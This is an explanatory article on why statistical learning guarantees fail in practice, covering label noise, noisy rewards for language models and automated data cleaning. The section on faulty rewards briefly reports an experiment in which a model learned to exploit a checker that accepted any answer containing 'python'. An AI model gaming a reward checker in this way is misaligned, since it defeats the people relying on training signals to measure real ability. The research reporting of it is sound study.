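# Why correct learning guarantees fail in practice: bad data, distribution shift and wrong assumptions

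## What a learning guarantee promises and what it assumes

A learning guarantee is a theorem that bounds how often a predictor will err on new cases, with a stated probability, provided that certain conditions hold. Such theorems come from statistical learning theory, a field between computer science and statistics that studies how much a finite set of examples can reveal about cases outside it. The conditions describe how the data arise. The proof shows that the bound follows from these conditions, but not that the hospitals, cameras, customers or other sources of the data satisfy them, so a system can fail even when its theorem is correct.

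Most of these theorems concern supervised learning, in which a training algorithm receives examples with the answers attached and produces a rule for answering new ones. For instance, the rule might sort hospital scans into "tumour" and "no tumour". Each example then pairs a scan (the input) with a radiologist's recorded diagnosis (the label). The algorithm searches a set of candidate rules, called the model class, for one that makes few mistakes on the examples. For a neural network, the class contains one rule for every possible setting of the network's adjustable numbers, which are called parameters or weights.

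The training error is the fraction of the training examples that the chosen rule gets wrong. The hospital cares about the true error, which is the probability of a mistake on a fresh case from the distribution, meaning the probabilities with which scans and diagnoses occur in that setting. Nobody can observe the true error, and the training error is a poor substitute because the algorithm chose the rule for doing well on those same examples. In *Machine Learning*, a textbook for courses at the University of Copenhagen, Seldin (2026) compares this to choosing an archer for a competition after each candidate takes one trial shot. With enough bad archers, one of them will probably hit the bullseye by luck and be chosen. The nearest-neighbour rule, which gives each scan the diagnosis of the most similar scan on file, is an extreme case. Its training error is zero because the scan most similar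 to any training scan is that scan itself.

Engineers therefore hold back some examples, the test set, and use them only to grade the finished rule.

### The margin around a test score

Suppose the hospital holds back 10,000 scans and the finished classifier disagrees with the recorded diagnosis on 500 of them, a measured error of 5%. How far off could the true error be? Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent bounded quantities, gives an answer. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the test set,

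|true error − measured error| ≤ √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) ),

where n is the number of test cases and δ is the risk of failure one is willing to run. For n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, ln(2/δ) is 3.689. Dividing by 20,000 and taking the root gives 0.0136, a margin of 1.36 percentage points, so the true error should lie between 3.64% and 6.36%.

The margin is the same for a model with a billion weights as for a simple rule of thumb, and it doesn't depend on the shape of the distribution. It depends heavily on the number of scans. With 1,000 scans the margin is 4.3 points, and narrowing it to half a point would take about 74,000. The chosen risk of failure has a smaller effect. With 10,000 scans, cutting that risk from one in twenty to one in a thousand widens the margin only from 1.36 to 1.95 points.

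The guarantee depends mainly on the test cases being independent. At the crucial step, the proof replaces the average of a product of n terms, one per test case, with the product of their averages, which is valid when the cases are independent. Seldin stresses that dependence can break the guarantee itself as well as the proof, since for some dependent data the measured average never converges to the true one. For example, if a test file holds the same scan 10,000 times, the measured error is either 0% or 100%, but the formula still gives a margin of 1.36 percentage points.

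The true error is fixed but unknown, so the 95% probability refers to the random draw of the test set. If a thousand hospitals each drew a test set and computed an interval, we would expect at most about fifty of the intervals to miss the true error, but no hospital could tell from its interval whether it had missed.

Strictly, then, the classifier probably disagrees with the recorded labels on between 3.64% and 6.36% of scans from the distribution that produced the test set. If a radiologist overlooked a tumour and the classifier found it, that scan counts as a classifier error. The interval does not cover a hospital across town, where different patients and a different scanner produce a different distribution. The error rate also counts a missed tumour and a false alarm as equally bad. In Seldin's fire alarm example, a missed fire costs a house worth 3,000,000 Danish kroner and a false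 call costs 2,000. Hoeffding's inequality still applies when errors have unequal losses, as long as the losses have an upper limit, but the margin widens in proportion to their range.

### From grading a rule to learning one

A learning guarantee is more ambitious than a test-set guarantee for one finished rule, because it has to hold before anyone knows which rule the algorithm will pick. The computer scientist Leslie Valiant proposed the standard form in 1984, now called "probably approximately correct", or PAC. "Approximately" means that the rule's true error is at most ε, and "probably" means that this holds with probability at least 1 − δ. In the version in *Understanding Machine Learning* (Ben-David, 2024), a model class is PAC learnable if one algorithm and one sample-size formula m(ε, δ) work for every distribution of inputs and every true labelling rule in the class.

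For a finite class of M rules the proof takes a few lines. A rule with true error above ε agrees with one random example with probability below 1 − ε, and with m independent examples with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). The chance that any of the bad rules survives all m examples is therefore at most M·e^(−εm). That falls below δ once

m > ln(M/δ) / ε.

Once there are enough scans, any rule in the class that makes no training mistakes meets the guarantee. With a million candidate rules, ε = 1% and δ = 0.05, about 1,700 scans are enough. The required number of scans grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates, which is why learning from a large class is possible.

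This version assumes that the problem is realizable: some rule in the class is exactly right. For tumours on scans that is hard to believe. The agnostic version drops the assumption and lowers the aim, so that the learned rule only has to come within ε of the best rule in the class, however good or bad that one is. Hoeffding's inequality, applied to all M rules at once, puts every rule's training error within √( ln(2M/δ) / (2m) ) of its true error, with probability at least 1 − δ. Choose m so that this margin is ε/2. The winner's true error is then at most its training error plus ε/2. Its training error is no higher than that of the best rule, which in turn is at most the best rule's true error plus ε/2. Adding up gives the promise, and the price is

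m ≥ 2·ln(2M/δ) / ε².

With the same numbers as before, this comes to about 350,000 scans, some two hundred times as many. The guarantee is also weaker. If the best rule in the class errs on 30% of scans, the learned rule may err on up to 31%.

Ben-David sums up the trade as strong results under strong assumptions against weaker results under none. "None" is right about the labelling rule and about little else, because the agnostic definition still has the training examples come independently from the very distribution on which the error counts. The conditions behind the guarantees are these:

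| Condition | For the hospital | Where it enters |
|---|---|---|
| Independent draws | Knowing one scan in the file tells nothing about which others are in it | Test-set margin, realizable and agnostic guarantees |
| One distribution | Scans in daily use occur with the same probabilities as those in the file | Test-set margin, realizable and agnostic guarantees |
| Correct labels | The recorded diagnosis is the true one | A premise of the realizable guarantee; elsewhere, needed to read "disagrees with the record" as "is wrong" |
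| The class contains the truth | Some setting of the weights diagnoses every scan correctly | Realizable guarantee only |

The test-set margin also requires that the classifier be chosen and adjusted without using the test scans. This requirement is part of independence.

When labels are wrong, the agnostic theorem and the test-set margin remain true of the records, errors included, but they are no longer statements about patients.

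### Why some assumption is unavoidable

Every learning guarantee assumes something about the rule behind the labels, and a small example from Seldin shows why. A university has 2n students, and the task is to predict from a student's number whether that student's birthday falls on an even or an odd day. The training data are n random picks from the student register. Suppose the model class contains every possible assignment of "even" and "odd" to student numbers. It then includes the true rule, so some rule in the class fits the data perfectly. But at least half of the students never appear in the data, and any rule can only guess their labels. The expected error is therefore at least a quarter, however large n is. With 2^(2n) candidate rules, the margin in the finite-class bound also never drops below 83 percentage points.

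The general result is the no-free-lunch theorem. It uses the VC dimension of a model class, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that rules in the class can label in every possible way. Linear rules on d measurements have VC dimension d + 1, and the class of all rules on an unlimited supply of inputs has infinite VC dimension. Sutherland (2024), in *Lower Bounds; No Free Lunch*, proves that for any learning algorithm that picks from the class and any sample size up to half the VC dimension, there is a distribution on which the algorithm has at least a one-in-seven chance of an error of 1/8 or more, even though some rule in the class gets every label right.

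The proof generalises the birthday example. It uses 2m equally likely inputs that the class can label in every possible way, and labels each by a coin flip. The training sample contains at most m of them. On the rest, the algorithm is wrong half the time, so its expected error, averaged over all labellings, is at least ½ × ½ = ¼. At least one labelling must therefore give an expected error of at least ¼. For that labelling, the error exceeds 1/8 with probability at least 1/7, because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

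This construction meets every condition in the table: the draws are independent, the distribution does not change, the labels are correct and the class contains the true rule. Learning still fails because the class is too rich for the sample. If the class includes every possible rule, it must contain the true one, but assuming so then rules nothing out. A guarantee therefore has to rest on some restriction that may be false. For yes-or-no labels, a class is PAC learnable, in the realizable or the agnostic sense, if and only if its VC dimension is finite.

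People sometimes draw larger conclusions from the no-free-lunch theorem. In the version David Wolpert published in 1996, all algorithms perform equally well on unseen inputs when averaged over all possible worlds. Sutherland answers that the world is not uniformly random, and that experience shows some model classes work better than others. Ben-David offers rats as evidence that useful restrictions exist. Rats that fall ill from poisoned bait quickly learn to avoid its taste, but when experimenters marked the bait with a sound instead, the rats never made the connection and went on eating. The same built-in bias that prevents rats from connecting sound with illness makes it possible for them to learn from taste. If a rat also attended to noise, light, temperature and the time of day, every meal would be unusual in some respect, and the rat could not tell which one to blame.

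### False theorems and loose ones

A system may fall short of its guarantee because the theorem is false. The best-known example in machine learning is the convergence theorem for Adam, the most popular method for adjusting a neural network's weights during training. After each batch of data, Adam moves every weight against the recent slope of the error and divides the step by a running average of the slope's recent size. The 2015 paper that introduced Adam included a purported proof that the average regret, meaning the excess loss per step over the best fixed choice in hindsight, would shrink to zero.

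The correction appeared in 2018 in *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond* (Reddi, Kale and Kumar, 2019, the version posted a year later). Reddi, Kale and Kumar found that the proof assumed Adam's effective step size never grows. It can grow because the running average gives older gradients less and less weight. Their counterexample has a single weight x between −1 and 1 and a loss whose slope cycles through C, −1, −1, with C greater than 2. If C = 3, the slopes add up to +1 over a full cycle, so the best choice is x = −1. With the example's setting, which discounts old gradients quickly, Adam scales the one large slope down to a step of about 1.05 units in the right direction, while the two small slopes produce steps totalling about 1.73 units in the wrong direction. Adam therefore ends up at x = +1, the worst point available.

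The proposed repair, AMSGrad, divides by the largest average so far, so the step size cannot grow back. Tran and Le (2019), in *On the Convergence Proof of AMSGrad and a New Version*, found that AMSGrad's own convergence proof wrongly treated varying settings as equal, and supplied a new proof. Heilman and Mohanty (2026), in *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited*, extended the counterexample to every constant choice of Adam's two memory settings, with slopes never larger than 3. It holds even when the slopes are drawn independently from one distribution, so good data would not have made the original theorem true. Engineers still use Adam more than AMSGrad, so a method can be useful even if the theorem about it is false.

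Another complaint is that the theorem is true but uninformative. Suppose the hospital's network has 10 million weights of 32 bits each and learned from 100,000 scans. The class is finite, with 2^320,000,000 members, so the finite-class bound applies. It guarantees only that the true error is at most 3,330 percentage points above the training error. Researchers call such a bound vacuous, because error can never exceed 100% anyway. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) notes that classical bounds for large models are often vacuous. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) explains that this happens because the usual measures of a class's richness grow with the number of parameters.

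Researchers have reduced the margin by basing it on the length of a model's shortest known description instead of its parameter count. If L bits describe the trained model, in a code fixed before seeing the data, the margin becomes √( (L·ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) ). If 1,000 bits were enough to describe the hospital's network, the margin would fall from 3,330 points to 5.9. A useful guarantee therefore depends on how far the model can be compressed. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) gave the first informative bounds for pretrained language models, with up to nearly a billion parameters. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and Amos, 2024) gave one for a model with 70 billion parameters, partly by counting individual word fragments as data points, with mathematics that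 does not require them to be independent.

*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) gives the strongest current result for billion-parameter language models. A "student" model trains on text it generates itself, a "teacher" model selects which samples it learns from, and the description of the student records only those selections. The resulting bound gets tighter as models grow, provided that the training data grow in proportion, but it applies to the student and not to the teacher it imitates. For language models that learn by trial and error on checkable tasks such as mathematics and programming, Zhu and colleagues compress the changes made by this training about 14,800-fold on average and guarantee an accuracy within 6 to 11% of the fine-tuned models' accuracy.

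As the bounds become informative, their assumptions matter more. Zhu and colleagues assume that the training prompts are independent draws from one distribution, and they do not cover environments that change between training and use. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026), which bounds the errors of language models that grade outputs, also assumes independent labelled samples from a single distribution.

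### A true theorem in the wrong place

Hoeffding's inequality is correct, and the hospital's margin of 1.36 points is narrow enough to act on. Now suppose that the 10,000 scans came from 800 patients, or that the radiologists' records are wrong in one case out of twenty-five, or that the hospital has since replaced its scanner. The formula's only inputs are n and δ, so it gives 1.36 points whether the test set is perfect or worthless. When a correct guarantee fails in practice in this way, the result looks the same as ever, and the only way to find the fault is to examine where the data came from.

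## Training on wrong labels

Suppose the hospital's radiologists record the wrong diagnosis for one scan in ten, and the algorithm learns from their records. The harm depends mostly on which scans are mislabeled.

The mildest case is random classification noise, which Dana Angluin and Philip Laird analysed in 1988. Every label flips with the same probability η, whatever the input and whatever happens to the other labels. A rule with true error e then disagrees with the records with probability

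η + (1 − 2η)·e.

At η = 10%, a perfect rule disagrees with 10% of the records, and a rule that is wrong about 5% of patients disagrees with 14%. As long as η is below one half, better rules disagree with fewer records. An algorithm that picks the rule with the fewest disagreements therefore finds the best one, given enough data, without knowing η.

Noise does make the rules harder to tell apart. If two rules differ by ε in true error, their rates of disagreement with the noisy labels differ by only (1 − 2η)·ε. Because the agnostic bound grows with 1/ε², random flips multiply the number of examples it requires by 1/(1 − 2η)². That factor is about 1.6 at 10% noise and 25 at 40%, so instead of 350,000 scans, the hospital would need about 550,000 at 10% noise and almost 9 million at 40%. At 50% the labels are completely random, so no amount of data is enough.

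### Errors that depend on the input

Small tumours are easier to miss than large ones, so radiologists' errors are not random. Suppose radiologists overlook every tumour below a certain size, and 4% of scans show such a tumour. A classifier that misses the same tumours but is otherwise correct matches every label, while a perfect classifier disagrees with 4% of them. Adding more scans labelled the same way strengthens the evidence for the wrong classifier.

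Let η(x) be the chance that the label of input x is wrong. A mistake on x adds to a rule's disagreement rate in proportion to 1 − 2η(x), so mistakes count for less where the labels are noisy. Suppose rule A is wrong on 3% of scans, all of a kind with 40% label noise, and rule B is wrong on 2% of scans, all with clean labels. A's mistakes add 0.6 points to its disagreement rate and B's add 2 points, so the algorithm chooses A, even though A makes more mistakes. If the class contains a perfect rule and no kind of input has more than half its labels wrong, the perfect rule still has the lowest disagreement rate. The risk of choosing a worse rule is greatest when the class has no perfect rule, or when most of the labels for some kind of input are wrong.

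### Four points and a linear rule

Even purely random label flips can do great damage, because practical algorithms rarely minimise the number of disagreements with the labels. Doing so for linear rules is computationally intractable in general, so engineers minimise a smooth substitute, such as the logistic loss. A linear rule multiplies the input's coordinates by weights, adds the results into a score and predicts "positive" if the score is above zero. The logistic loss for each example is ln(1 + e^(−z)), where z is the score if the label is positive and minus the score if it is negative. The loss is almost zero for a confident right prediction and roughly the size of the score for a confident wrong one.

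In 2010 Philip Long and Rocco Servedio showed how badly this substitution can fail. *What killed the Convex Booster?* (Mansour, Nock and Williamson, 2022) restates their example with four points, all labeled positive: (1, 0), two copies of (γ, −γ), and (γ, 5γ), where γ is a small number, such as 0.01. Without noise the problem is easy, since the weights (1, 0) give every point a positive score. Scaling up these weights lowers the loss further without changing any prediction.

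Now flip 10% of the labels, so that each point appears nine times as positive for every time it appears as negative. The weights that minimise the logistic loss are about (2.32, 18.8), with these results:

| Point | Copies | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 2.32 | right |
| (0.01, −0.01) | 2 | −0.16 | wrong |
| (0.01, 0.05) | 1 | 0.96 | right |

The classifier gets half of the points wrong because label noise penalizes high scores. For any single point with 10% of its labels flipped, the loss is lowest at a score of ln 9, about 2.2. Above that, raising the score increases the loss on the flipped labels more than it reduces the loss on the correct ones. The score of (1, 0) equals the first weight, so the first weight stays near 2.2 and contributes only about 0.02 to the score of each other point. Any further increase in their scores must come from the second weight. Each unit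 of the second weight adds 0.05 to the score of (0.01, 0.05) and subtracts 0.01 from the score of each of the two copies of (0.01, −0.01). Increasing it lowers the total loss at first, because the gain of 0.05 outweighs the combined drop of 0.02. By the time the two effects balance, both copies have negative scores and are misclassified.

The weights (2.2, 0) would classify all four points correctly, but their average loss is 0.595, higher than the 0.568 of the weights that misclassify half of them. An algorithm that minimized disagreements with the labels would have chosen the correct rule, because that rule disagrees with 10% of the noisy labels and the other disagrees with 50%. A larger sample would not help, because it would contain the same points in the same proportions.

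The general theorem, which Long and Servedio (2021) restate in *The perils of being unhinged*, covers every "convex potential", meaning a smooth convex loss that never rises as the score improves, slopes downward at zero and approaches zero for confident correct answers. For any such loss and any noise rate between 0 and one half, there is a data set that some linear rule classifies perfectly, with a margin, but on which the loss-minimising rule is wrong half the time. The data set may depend on the loss and the noise rate. With 1% of labels flipped, minimising the logistic loss classifies all four points correctly at γ = 0.01 but fails again at γ = 0.008. The theorem therefore rules out a general guarantee for these losses, but it does not imply that learning will fail on a particular noisy data set.

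### The dispute over the cause

Hundreds of papers followed, and according to Mansour and colleagues almost all of them blamed either the convex loss or boosting. Boosting builds a strong rule by adding up weak ones, each chosen to correct the examples that the sum so far handles badly. In *Composite Binary Losses* (2018, first posted in 2009), Reid and Williamson even stated that all convex proper losses lack robustness to label noise. A proper loss is one whose expected value is lowest when the predicted probability is the true one. Williamson also co-wrote the later paper that defends the loss.

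In 2015 van Rooyen and colleagues proposed a different loss for learning from wrong labels, the "unhinged" loss 1 − z, which is convex but has no lower bound. If the length of the weight vector is limited, the loss is lowest when the vector points in the direction of the average of label times input. Flipping labels at random with probability η shrinks this average by a factor of 1 − 2η but does not change its direction, so noise does not change the classifier. Long and Servedio replied with an example in which the classifier is equally bad with and without noise. A quarter of the data are at (1, 0), a quarter are close to (0.05, 1) and half are at (0.05, −0.1), all labelled positive. The average is about (0.29, 0.20), which gives the last group a negative score, so half of the data are misclassified even with no flipped labels. Long and Servedio add that the unhinged loss does reasonably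 well on natural data.

Mansour and colleagues changed the model class instead. Their boosting algorithm follows the scheme in Long and Servedio's theorem and accepts the same losses, but can build decision trees and nearest-neighbour rules as well as linear rules. A decision tree sorts inputs into groups by yes-or-no questions and gives each group its own score. In a group where a share p of the true labels are positive, flipping labels at random with probability η changes the share to η + (1 − 2η)·p, which is on the same side of one half as before, so with a symmetric loss such as the logistic, no group's answer changes. On the four points, 90% of the labels are positive, so a tree with no questions gives every point a score of 2.2 and is right after one step. In their tests with four losses, trees and nearest neighbours always reached the best possible prediction, while linear rules fell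 to coin-flip accuracy once γ was small enough.

Because all four points have positive labels, a linear rule with a constant term would also succeed here. If we add a mirror image of each point with a negative label, symmetry makes the constant term useless. A tree still succeeds by testing whether the first coordinate is above zero.

The linear class fails because it contains a rule that classifies every point correctly but no rule that gives the right probabilities. The true chance of a positive label is 90% at every point, which requires a score of 2.2 everywhere. If the first weight is 2.2, the second would have to be about −218 to give that score at (0.01, −0.01) and about 44 at (0.01, 0.05). A proper loss is lowest on average when the probabilities are accurate. No linear rule achieves this, and the one with the lowest loss misclassifies two points.

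Mansour and colleagues also argue that blaming the linear class alone would go too far, as blaming the loss or the algorithm did. They instead blame "parameterisation", which means fixing each part of the system in a particular form. The example supports their first claim, because replacing the linear class cures the failure, but so does keeping it and counting disagreements. No single part is therefore the sole cause. "Parameterisation" explains less, because it covers almost every decision an engineer makes, and blaming it does not identify which one to change.

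However, the paper's guarantee for trees uses a number of boosting rounds that grows exponentially with the number of rounds for linear rules. The analysis also assumes that the algorithm trains on the whole domain, so that every point appears with all its right and wrong labels. In a real hospital, each scan appears once, so a rule that copies the diagnosis of the most similar scan will copy the wrong diagnoses too.

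### Networks that can fit any labels

Neural networks are flexible enough to do the same. In 2016 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues assigned random labels to the 50,000 training images of a standard dataset. Ordinary image networks learned to reproduce all of the labels, but could do no better than chance on new images. Zero training error is therefore no evidence that the labels are right, or even that they are related to the images.

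A year later David Rolnick and colleagues found that networks can also tolerate a lot of random label noise. A network for handwritten digits stayed above 90% accuracy when randomly labelled examples outnumbered correctly labelled ones by a hundred to one. A random label is right one time in ten, so out of 101 labels for a digit, about 11 are correct and about 10 go to each wrong digit. With enough examples, that small margin is enough for the network to learn the right answer. Other work from the period found that networks tend to learn the common pattern first and memorise individual wrong labels later, which is a reason to stop training early.

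### Wrong rewards for language models

Much of the recent evidence comes from language models that learn to solve mathematics and programming problems by trial and error. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes several answers to each problem and a program checks them, for instance against an answer key. Accepted answers earn a reward of 1 and the others 0, so an error in the key or the checker acts as a wrong label. The usual algorithm, GRPO, compares each answer's reward with the average for that problem, then makes answers above the average more likely and those below it less likely.

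*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyses how random errors by the checker affect learning. If the checker rejects a share a of right answers and accepts a share b of wrong ones, a right answer receives an average reward of 1 − a and a wrong one receives b. In the paper's equations, the model improves if the difference, J = 1 − a − b, is positive, drifts if it is zero and gets worse if it is negative. When both shares equal η, J is 1 − 2η, the same factor as in random classification noise. When a 3-billion-parameter model was trained to write Python programs, the direction of learning changed at the predicted point, J = 0.

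The equations also imply that noise changes only the speed of learning, provided J is positive and the model sometimes finds a right answer at the start. But the slowdown can be severe. With a perfect checker, the share of wrong answers eventually falls in inverse proportion to the square of training time, but if the checker rejects some right answers, it falls only in inverse proportion to time. Real training runs end before the difference disappears. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards, lists programming scores from these experiments of 14.6 to 16.0 at J = 0.3, compared with 20.8 with clean rewards.

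By this reasoning, a model should learn nothing from a reward decided by a coin flip, which has J = 0. Yet *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li et al., June 2025) reported that training with such a reward raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, by 21.4 percentage points on the MATH-500 benchmark. Rewarding wrong answers raised it by 24.1 points, and rewarding correct ones by 29.1. Other model families, such as Llama and OLMo, mostly stayed the same or got worse when trained with random rewards or rewards for wrong answers.

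Shao and colleagues suspected that training was strengthening a habit the model already had. Qwen often writes its solutions as Python code, though it cannot run the code, and it was right 60.9% of the time with code and 28.0% without. The share of solutions written as code rose from 65% to over 90% during training. In the February 2026 revision of their paper, they attribute this rise to clipping, a part of GRPO that limits how much one update can change a word's probability. If the limit is a factor of 1.2, a word with probability 0.5 reaches it at 0.6, but a word with probability 0.85 can never reach it, because 0.85 times 1.2 is 1.02 and a probability cannot exceed 1. Even random rewards can therefore reinforce what the model was already likely to write.

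### Had the model seen the test?

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) offered a simpler explanation in *Reasoning or Memorization?*. They gave Qwen the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, and it completed the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On a benchmark published after Qwen's release, the rate was zero for both models. Qwen's original training data evidently included many of the test problems, so a higher score could come from better recall. Part of the apparent gain also came from formatting. The official chat template lowered Qwen's starting score, and training largely restored it to the level the model already reached without the template.

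Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems that the model could not have memorized. Only correct rewards led to steady improvement on them. Random rewards made training unstable, and inverted rewards quickly ruined the model's performance. The comparison is not quite even, because the correct reward gave partial credit for near misses while the random reward gave either full credit or none. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that random rewards teach mathematics.

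*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) supports the memory explanation for Qwen and traces the effect to particular layers of the model. After training with false rewards, Qwen became more certain of the answers to MATH-500 problems and less able to predict the text of the problems. Adjusting certain units in these layers could strengthen or suppress Qwen's advantage on problems it had seen.

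But Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, found gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models too, and calculated that the clipping bias is too small for a model to learn anything from it alone. They tested mainly on MATH-500, but Llama recalls that benchmark poorly, so memory is a weak explanation for its gains. Gupta and Joshi consider the mechanism an open question. Shao and colleagues say in their revised paper that such gains need not reflect a real improvement in capability.

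### When the wrong answers are the model's own

The result for wrong answers had a separate problem because some of those answers were right. Shao and colleagues took them from the model's own apparent mistakes. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, checked 20 of them and found that 8 were correct. In some cases the original key listed only one of several valid answers, and in others the checker failed to recognise an equivalent form. A fuller check with GPT-5 Pro, a second language model and human reviewers removed 16.4% of the data.

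Training on the remaining 12,769 problems, all with wrong answers, left Qwen 8.5 to 10 points below the same model trained on correct answers. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. The damage grew with the share of wrong answers, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 at 100%. When Zhu and Kang used random numbers as the answer key, the model did worse than before training.

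Zhu and Kang conclude that the earlier claims of robustness are invalid. Their evidence is strong for wrong answer keys, although the model trained on them still beat the untrained one when each had a single attempt per problem. That evidence does not apply to the coin-flip result, which used no answer key that could have been contaminated.

Their experiments also show why errors that depend on the question do more harm than random ones. In a study that Gupta and Joshi review, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 when the rewards for 40% of the questions were flipped at random, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. Other models tolerate less noise, and Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%. When the wrong answers in the key come from the model's own mistakes, however, training rewards the model each time it repeats a mistake it already tends to make. Zhu and Kang's model received 149% more reward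 on the wrong data than on the clean data but learned less. Methods that correct for a known rate of random errors did not help, because they assume that the errors are unrelated to the question.

An error that is rare at first can still ruin training if the model learns to trigger it. Gupta and Joshi describe an arithmetic experiment in which the checker wrongly accepted answers containing the keyword "python". The model's final accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a sound checker. When a similar fault worked only half the time, the model did not learn to use it. In their survey, they conclude that the pattern of the errors matters more than their number, but the evidence is narrow because 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family.

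Human errors follow patterns too. Zhu and Kang examined 600 training examples from BIRD, a collection of questions paired with database queries, and found errors in 372 of them. The five models they tested were 5 to 12% less accurate when trained on the original examples than when trained on the corrected ones. In Gupta and Joshi's survey, rechecking the labels was the only remedy that worked against wrong answer keys.

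## Data cleaning: methods, benefits and harms

Checking labels by hand works but is slow. For *OptiMind* (2025), a project that trains small language models to formulate optimization problems, professors and doctoral students spent a month correcting benchmark problems and reviewed each benchmark four times. Few organisations can do that for millions of records, so most data cleaning is automatic. A program looks for entries that seem wrong and then deletes, corrects or replaces them.

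Data cleaning also fixes errors other than wrong labels. In patient records, a blood pressure may be missing, the same patient may appear twice, one clerk may write "CA" where another writes "California", and a reading may be far from all the others. The usual repairs are simple: fill the gap with the column's average or most common value, delete the second copy, merge the two spellings, and replace the extreme reading. Finding the errors is often harder. An empty cell is obvious, but the file alone does not show whether an extreme reading comes from a typing mistake or an unusual patient.

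### Finding wrong labels with confident learning

Confident learning is a widely used method for finding wrong labels automatically. It compares each recorded label with the prediction of a model trained on other records. In *Confident Learning*, Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019) combined older techniques into this method and released it as a free program called cleanlab. Suppose the hospital has 10,000 scans, 9,000 recorded as clear and 1,000 as tumours.

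The program splits the scans into four parts, trains a model on three of them and uses it to predict the diagnoses in the fourth. It repeats this for each part, so every scan gets a predicted probability of each diagnosis from a model that was not trained on that scan's label. A model trained on the label might have memorised it.

It then sets a threshold for each class. The threshold for "tumour" is the average tumour probability among scans recorded as tumours, and it calculates the threshold for "clear" in the same way. Suppose the thresholds are 0.7 and 0.9. A scan recorded as clear counts as a probable missed tumour if its tumour probability is at least 0.7. At 0.6, "tumour" would still be the more likely diagnosis, but the scan would not be counted in either class, because its clear probability of 0.4 is also below the threshold. Separate thresholds help because models are often more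 confident about some classes than others.

Suppose 6,000 of the scans recorded as clear pass a threshold, 5,940 of them as clear and 60 as tumours. Of the scans recorded as tumours, 800 pass, 760 as tumours and 40 as clear. The program scales each row of counts up to the full number of scans with that label, which gives an estimate for the whole file:

| Recorded as | Truly clear | Truly a tumour | Total |
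|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 8,910 | 90 | 9,000 |
| Tumour | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

By this estimate 140 labels are wrong, and the radiologists miss 90 of 1,040 tumours, or 8.7%. The program can pick out the wrong labels by ranking scans by margin, the probability of the other diagnosis minus that of the recorded one. It takes the top 90 scans recorded as clear and the top 50 recorded as tumours. The default variant skips the ranking and takes the 60 scans recorded as clear and the 40 recorded as tumours that passed the threshold for the other class. The hospital can delete the listed scans and retrain, giving the remaining tumour scans slightly more weight to make up for the missing ones. It can also send the list to a radiologist, which costs more but allows a person to overrule the model.

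Northcutt and colleagues prove that the method finds all the wrong labels and no others under certain conditions. The predicted probabilities may be inaccurate, but not by enough to fall on the wrong side of a threshold. Each label must be more likely to be given to an example of its own class than to an example of any other class. The chance of a labelling error must depend only on the true class. For example, radiologists may miss tumours more often than they raise false alarms, but they must be equally likely to miss any tumour.

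The small tumours that radiologists overlook break this last condition, because the records label these scans as clear and the model learns to do the same. It might give each one a 95% chance of being clear, which is above the threshold of 0.9, so the program counts them all as correctly labelled. If one careful radiologist did record a few small tumours, those labels would contradict the model by a margin of 0.9. The program would list them as errors, and deleting them would make the records less accurate, though more consistent.

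In their controlled tests, Northcutt and colleagues flipped labels at random, at rates that depended only on the class, so the data met this condition by construction. Results on natural errors are mixed. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) applied confident learning to CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, and found that the flagged labels did not match the errors that people recognised. *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) looks for labels that conflict with the shared prediction of several models. On ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, this method found most of the errors that confident learning had found and many more. However, it does not catch a mistake that all the models learned from the same kind of records.

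### How often cleaning helps

In *CleanML*, Li, Rao and colleagues (2019) tested automatic cleaning on 14 real datasets with seven standard learning algorithms. For each combination of dataset, algorithm and cleaning method, they split the data at random 20 times, each time training on 70% and testing on the rest. They then used a significance test, corrected for the large number of comparisons, to judge whether cleaning had helped, hurt or made no clear difference. For missing values, they compared filling the gaps against deleting the incomplete rows.

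| Error | Experiments | Helped | No clear difference | Hurt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing values | 294 | 49% | 27% | 24% |
| Wrong labels | 182 | 47% | 38% | 15% |
| Outliers | 560 | 31% | 61% | 8% |
| Inconsistent records | 56 | 12% | 88% | 0% |
| Duplicates | 112 | 11% | 67% | 22% |

Across all 1,204 experiments, cleaning helped in 35% and hurt in 14%. Much of the harm came from bad guesses, since filled-in values can be far from the truth and the duplicate detectors deleted records of different things that looked alike. A sophisticated statistical method for repairing values did no better overall than simple averages. Trying several methods and keeping the one that did best on held-back training data removed the harm from cleaning outliers, but duplicate removal still hurt in three of eight cases.

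The 47% success rate for wrong labels overstates how well confident learning, the method used there, worked. Half of those experiments compared the original and corrected labels of the test set, and they account for 68 of the 85 successes. Correcting a test label changes the score but not the predictions. Correcting the training labels helped in 17 experiments and hurt in 20.

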